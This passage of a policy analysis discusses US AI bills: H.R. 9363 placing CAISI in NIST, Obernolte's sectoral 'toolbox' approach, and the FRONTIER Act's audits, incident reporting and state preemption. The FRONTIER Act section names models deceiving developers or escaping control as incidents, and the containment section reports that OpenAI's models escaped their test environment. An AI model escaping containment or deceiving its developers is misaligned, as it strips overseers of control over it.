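The committee adopted three Democratic amendments to H.R. 9363 by voice vote. Bill Foster of Illinois added work on standards for AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with little supervision. Foushee added research on interpretability, the study of how a model arrives at its answers. George Whitesides of California gave the centre the job of tracking AI systems that do AI research on their own. Such systems could make models improve faster than the government can test them.

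These additions restore part of the safety goal that the bill dropped, because an agent that ignores its instructions is a safety problem even if no foreign government or criminal is involved. The amendments do not restore all of the earlier mission. Foushee proposed adding assessments of AI's safety for children but withdrew the amendment, according to the House Science Committee.

The committee then approved the bill 29–0. In August 2026 the bill tracker Modern Action still listed that vote as the latest action, and the bill has as little time left as the CREATE AI Act. The Senate's proposal, the *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2026* (U.S. Congress, 2026), again combines an AI centre with testbeds and international cooperation. Lofgren, the House committee's likely next chair, said she would have supported the $100 million amendment, so a new version in 2027 could provide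 more money.

Meanwhile, the centre's head, Chris Fall, resigned in July 2026 after three months, according to PYMNTS's *US AI Safety Chief Chris Fall Resigns After 3 Months* (2026). By November the centre had no permanent leader, had stopped publishing its research, and had staff reporting to the White House, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026).

H.R. 9363 would address some of this. It would place the centre in NIST by law and require the commerce secretary to appoint a director within three months. But the director would have no fixed term or protection from dismissal and could choose whether to publish any evaluation, so an administration could legally withhold the centre's findings. The 2024 bill would have given staff and outsiders a confidential way to report breaches of scientific integrity. The new bill would only require the centre's publications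 to follow NIST's normal review where the director finds it practicable.

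## How do NIST's voluntary standards fit Obernolte's plan for regulating AI?

Obernolte wants NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) to develop tests for AI, and he wants other agencies to do most of the regulating. Under this sectoral approach, each agency would use the powers it already has to regulate AI in its own field. For example, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) would oversee AI in medical devices, and the aviation regulator would oversee AI in aircraft. CAISI would supply the agencies with what he calls a "regulatory toolbox".

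His main reason is that a model's danger depends on how it is used. In February 2026 he told a Washington conference that a model could be too risky for a pacemaker but "completely benign" in a video game, according to MeriTalk. He had made the same point in April 2025 and credited it to NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide for organizations that build or use AI.

In the 2025 speech covered by Nextgov's *Obernolte calls on fellow lawmakers to tackle sector-specific AI regulation* (2025), Obernolte said the toolbox should contain methods for testing AI, "sandboxes" where regulators could try out risky systems under controlled conditions, and a pool of technical staff for agencies to draw on. "We can't expect all of our sectoral regulators to be experts on AI," he said. CAISI is much better placed to provide the methods than the staff, since H.R. 9363 would let it hire only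 15 specially paid experts.

### How a regulator would use the toolbox

Suppose a company wants to sell an insulin pump in which an AI model chooses each dose. NIST has published a method for measuring how much a model's answers change when its input data are slightly wrong. The FDA adapts the method to the pump by feeding the model the kinds of errors glucose sensors make. It then decides how large a dosing error it will accept, requires the company to submit its test results, and approves or rejects the pump.

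NIST's method is voluntary until an agency with legal powers requires companies to use it. A banking regulator could use the same method on a model that approves loans but set a different pass mark. This division of labour makes sense because NIST knows how to measure things and the FDA knows which errors harm patients. But it only works if the FDA has enough skilled staff to choose a suitable test and understand the results.

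Suppose the company is also a large AI developer and has shown CAISI its internal test records under a voluntary agreement. The records show that the model sometimes misreads corrupted data. Under H.R. 9363, the FDA could not use those records to regulate the company's related activities. The agency could still run NIST's published test and use its own powers to demand new evidence from the company.

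The ban is therefore compatible with the toolbox argument, but it makes the toolbox less useful. The FDA might not know which weakness to look for, even when another part of the government does. CAISI could reduce this problem by publishing a general test for that kind of weakness without revealing where it got the idea.

A larger gap in sectoral regulation is that no regulator is clearly responsible for a general-purpose model's dangerous capabilities. If a model can help someone attack a power grid, that danger exists before anyone puts the model into a medical device or a bank.

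### The other NIST bills of June 2026

The Science Committee took the same voluntary approach in five other bills at its June 2026 markup. Four of the members who offered the rewritten texts were Democrats, according to the committee's record.

| Bill | What NIST would do | Rewritten text offered by | Vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| H.R. 9341, AI-Ready Federal Data Guidelines Act | Write guidelines to help agencies prepare data for training AI | No rewrite | 29–0 |
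| H.R. 6461, READ AI Models Act | Test templates for documenting how developers built and evaluated a model | Sarah McBride (D-Delaware) | 35–0 |
| H.R. 8893, Protecting Consumers from Deceptive AI Act | Support standards for detecting AI-generated content and tracing its origin | Valerie Foushee (D-North Carolina) | 35–0 |
| H.R. 9333, AI Flaw Reporting and Security Enhancement Act | Run a voluntary reporting programme and a national database of AI flaws | Deborah Ross (D-North Carolina) | 29–0 |
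| H.R. 9372, on data-centre energy | Improve the measurement of data centres' energy and water use | Suhas Subramanyam (D-Virginia) | 34–1 |

Several of these would add to the toolbox. If developers used a common template, for example, an FDA reviewer could compare two models without first working out how each company describes its tests. The voluntary approach looks weakest for the flaw database, because a company with an embarrassing flaw has the least reason to report it.

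Obernolte contributed an amendment to the data-centre bill. It would have the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's audit agency, assess liquid cooling, and it calls for government-wide guidance on the technology. Liquid cooling uses fluid instead of air to carry heat away from tightly packed AI chips. His Great American AI Act also has sections on liquid cooling and model documentation, so he evidently supports more of this programme than his one amendment suggests. None of the 11 AI bills that cleared committee over the summer had reached the House floor by 17 September, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026).

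### The request to GAO

Congress has to know which rules already apply to AI before it can decide where new ones are needed. According to the House Science Committee, Babin and Obernolte asked GAO in February 2026 to review federal and state laws on AI, including older laws that may apply to it. Such a review could show where sectoral regulators already have enough power and where they don't.

GAO reviews often take a year or more. Obernolte released the Great American AI Act four months after his request, so he probably wrote it without GAO's answer.

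### From voluntary tests to legal duties

The Great American AI Act, a June discussion draft in the U.S. Congress, would regulate the most advanced models directly, regardless of how they are used. Obernolte and Trahan developed that part into a separate bill, H.R. 9925, the *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), and introduced it on 23 July with two other Republicans and two other Democrats.

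The FRONTIER Act's duties are mandatory and increase with the developer's size. Each group in the table also has the duties of the groups above it.

| Developer | Who qualifies | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier | Anyone who has trained a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations | Publish a report on each new model; report critical safety incidents within 72 hours |
| Large | Over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years | Publish and follow a safety framework; hire an outside auditor every year; register with the Commerce Department; report regularly on risks from internal use |
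| Very large | Over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over three years | Retain a government-licensed auditor for continuing assessments |

Critical safety incidents include the theft of a model, loss of control over it, and some cases in which it deceives its developer. The duties mostly concern "catastrophic risk", which the bill defines as a foreseeable risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does over $1 billion in damage. The incident must also involve a model helping with a weapon, committing a serious crime or cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or escaping control. Companies that break these rules could face fines of up to $1 million a day for each violation.

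The bill provides for two kinds of audit. A yearly audit checks whether a company has followed its own safety framework. For the largest companies, licensed auditors called independent verification organizations would judge whether the framework and the company's other precautions are good enough. Their standard is that a model's expected benefits must outweigh its catastrophic risks. This will be hard to apply consistently because there is no agreed way to measure either the benefits or the risks.

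A licensed auditor could see the company's unredacted records. At least every six months, the auditor would send a report to the company and the government at the same time. The company would have 14 days to explain how it would respond to any recommendations, and the auditor would then have a week to judge whether that response was adequate. The company would also have to publish a redacted copy of the report.

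The text doesn't directly require the company to follow the recommendations, though Commerce Department rules could in some circumstances. But if an auditor found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to tell the commerce secretary within 72 hours, and the secretary could suspend development or use of the model. A first order could last up to 45 days, and a final order would last 90 days and be renewable.

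The government could raise the computing threshold but not lower it, so if a developer later found a way to build a dangerous model with less computing power, it would escape the duties. H.R. 9363 avoids this problem because it has no computing threshold.

### What CAISI would do

The June draft would give CAISI a central part in regulation. The centre would:

- license the auditors, set their qualifications and conflict-of-interest rules, and revoke licences;
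- review their reports, order extra audits and refer violations to the Attorney General;
- receive reports of safety incidents from developers and the public;
- produce resources that help other agencies evaluate AI systems.

Only the last of these is the toolbox Obernolte described in February. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, reads the draft as moving CAISI out of NIST and making it "quasi-regulatory". That reading is reasonable, because the draft requires the commerce secretary to establish the centre but does not place it within NIST. The draft also keeps a ban on using information to regulate the companies that shared it with the centre. A developer could argue that the ban covers audit reports, which would undermine the audits.

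The FRONTIER Act drops the ban and all mention of CAISI. A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would license the auditors, write the rules and receive the incident reports. CAISI could then remain a testing centre without regulatory powers, as H.R. 9363 proposes.

CAISI's methods could still acquire legal force. The commerce secretary would have to apply any relevant methods the secretary had published, which could include CAISI's, before making the finding needed for a final order against a model. Developers would also have to explain how their frameworks use widely accepted national and international practices, and NIST's standards are an obvious source. The Under Secretary would be the regulator that uses the toolbox, similar to the FDA example. The bill leaves open whether the Under Secretary would have a technical staff or depend on CAISI's.

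### Has Obernolte changed his position?

Obernolte has mostly added to his earlier plan. In February he already wanted sectoral regulation, a law codifying CAISI, and a federal law limiting what states could do. He said of his 2025 support for a ten-year ban on state AI laws that "the federal government needs to go first and define where the lanes are". The FRONTIER Act doesn't take powers away from sectoral regulators, and it would still limit the states.

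But the FRONTIER Act does depart from his argument that risk depends on how someone uses a model, because it gives developers duties before anyone has chosen a use. Obernolte's answer seems to be that a few models are powerful enough to be an exception. In a statement published by his office, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), he said the bill focuses on "the largest developers and most advanced models" and would protect Americans from catastrophic risk. The exception is defensible, since the sectoral approach leaves this gap, but it goes well beyond a voluntary toolbox.

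He also had a practical reason to compromise. He told the February conference that any substantive bill would need 60 votes in the Senate, and therefore support from both parties. Bullock reported that Obernolte had spent months looking for a Democrat willing to support a bill that overrode state laws.

The Speaker referred the FRONTIER Act to Energy and Commerce first and to the Science Committee for the parts within its jurisdiction. Subramanyam, one of its sponsors, hoped for a markup in September, but on 9 September LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) still listed the referral as the bill's latest action. Like Obernolte's other bills, it will lapse unless it becomes law before this Congress ends on 3 January 2027.

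### Are the federal duties worth the loss of state laws?

Many AI safety advocates like the federal duties but think the states would lose too much power. Bullock called the June draft the best federal framework yet proposed for frontier AI, but judged it harmful overall because for three years it would override any state law "specifically regulating" the development of AI models. He said he would accept federal rules on audits, transparency and incident reports that replaced only state rules on the same subjects.

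The FRONTIER Act comes close to that exchange. It limits preemption to those three subjects, and the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office names the California, New York and Illinois laws the act targets. States could still enforce general laws, regulate how people use AI and protect children from it. Their attorneys general could also sue developers for breaking the federal rules.

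The FRONTIER Act's preemption still has three problems. It has no end date, whereas the June draft's would expire after three years. Read literally, its incident-reporting clause would also stop states from requiring reports from developers of smaller models, even though no federal duty would cover them. And *Congress moves at tech pace* points out that the preemption could survive if a court struck down the federal transparency duties. Adding a sentence that makes the preemption depend on those duties would solve this last problem, and the sponsors have little reason to refuse it.

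J.B. Branch of Public Citizen, a consumer group, said the law proposed in the June draft would be "just words on paper" without federal workers to enforce it, according to Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026). The draft partly addressed this by authorizing money for CAISI. Branch's objection is stronger against the FRONTIER Act, which authorizes none and provides only for registration fees.

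### What some Democrats want added

Foushee's proposal for child-safety assessments at CAISI was one of several child-safety measures that Democrats proposed and withdrew in June. Others were amendments to the content bill on verifying users' ages and sharing screen-time information between platforms. The FRONTIER Act leaves child safety to the states. That protects existing state laws but gives children no new federal protection, and the act's definition of catastrophic risk excludes nearly all the harms that parents worry about.

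Subramanyam wants rules on containment, the measures that keep a model inside its test environment, because OpenAI's models escaped theirs before the attack on Hugging Face. He said in Defense One's *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act* (2026) that the bill assumes companies will work on containment, but he wants explicit requirements.

The existing text would help somewhat because it covers models that a company uses only internally and requires developers to report a loss of control. Erin Houchin, a Republican sponsor, cited the escape as the kind of incident that should not stay "behind closed doors". But reporting comes after the failure, so Subramanyam has the stronger argument. Congress could add a sentence requiring containment and leave the technical details to the Under Secretary, who would have to review the rules every year. CAISI could develop the tests.

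### Would the rules slow innovation?

Obernolte's party has long worried that regulation will slow American AI companies. The industry group NetChoice made a similar argument against the June draft, telling the Washington Examiner that "aggressive" audits could put trade secrets at risk. The Cato Institute, which favours free markets, thought building up CAISI could help the industry if the centre kept its "current shape and responsibility". His party and these groups would therefore be easier to win over with H.R. 9363 than with a law that makes CAISI a regulator.

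The FRONTIER Act partly addresses the objection. Only very large developers would need licensed auditors, and companies could redact trade secrets from what they publish. Scott Franklin, a Florida Republican and a sponsor, said the bill would affect only a "handful of companies" and spare start-ups. That is nearly right, because few small companies can afford to train a frontier model, but any that did would have some duties, since the lowest tier has no minimum revenue.

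The FRONTIER Act might even protect developers from more abrupt action. Bullock wrote that in June 2026 the administration used export controls to bar foreigners from Anthropic's Fable 5 model, which in practice forced the company to withdraw it from public use. Under the act, the federal government could restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk only by issuing one of the act's emergency orders, which would come with written reasons, a hearing and court review.

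Some Republicans instead object to federal preemption itself. Chip Roy of Texas called it a "non-starter", and lighter duties would not satisfy him. Obernolte could drop preemption to win over members like Roy and many of the safety groups, but he would lose the single national standard that he and much of the industry want.
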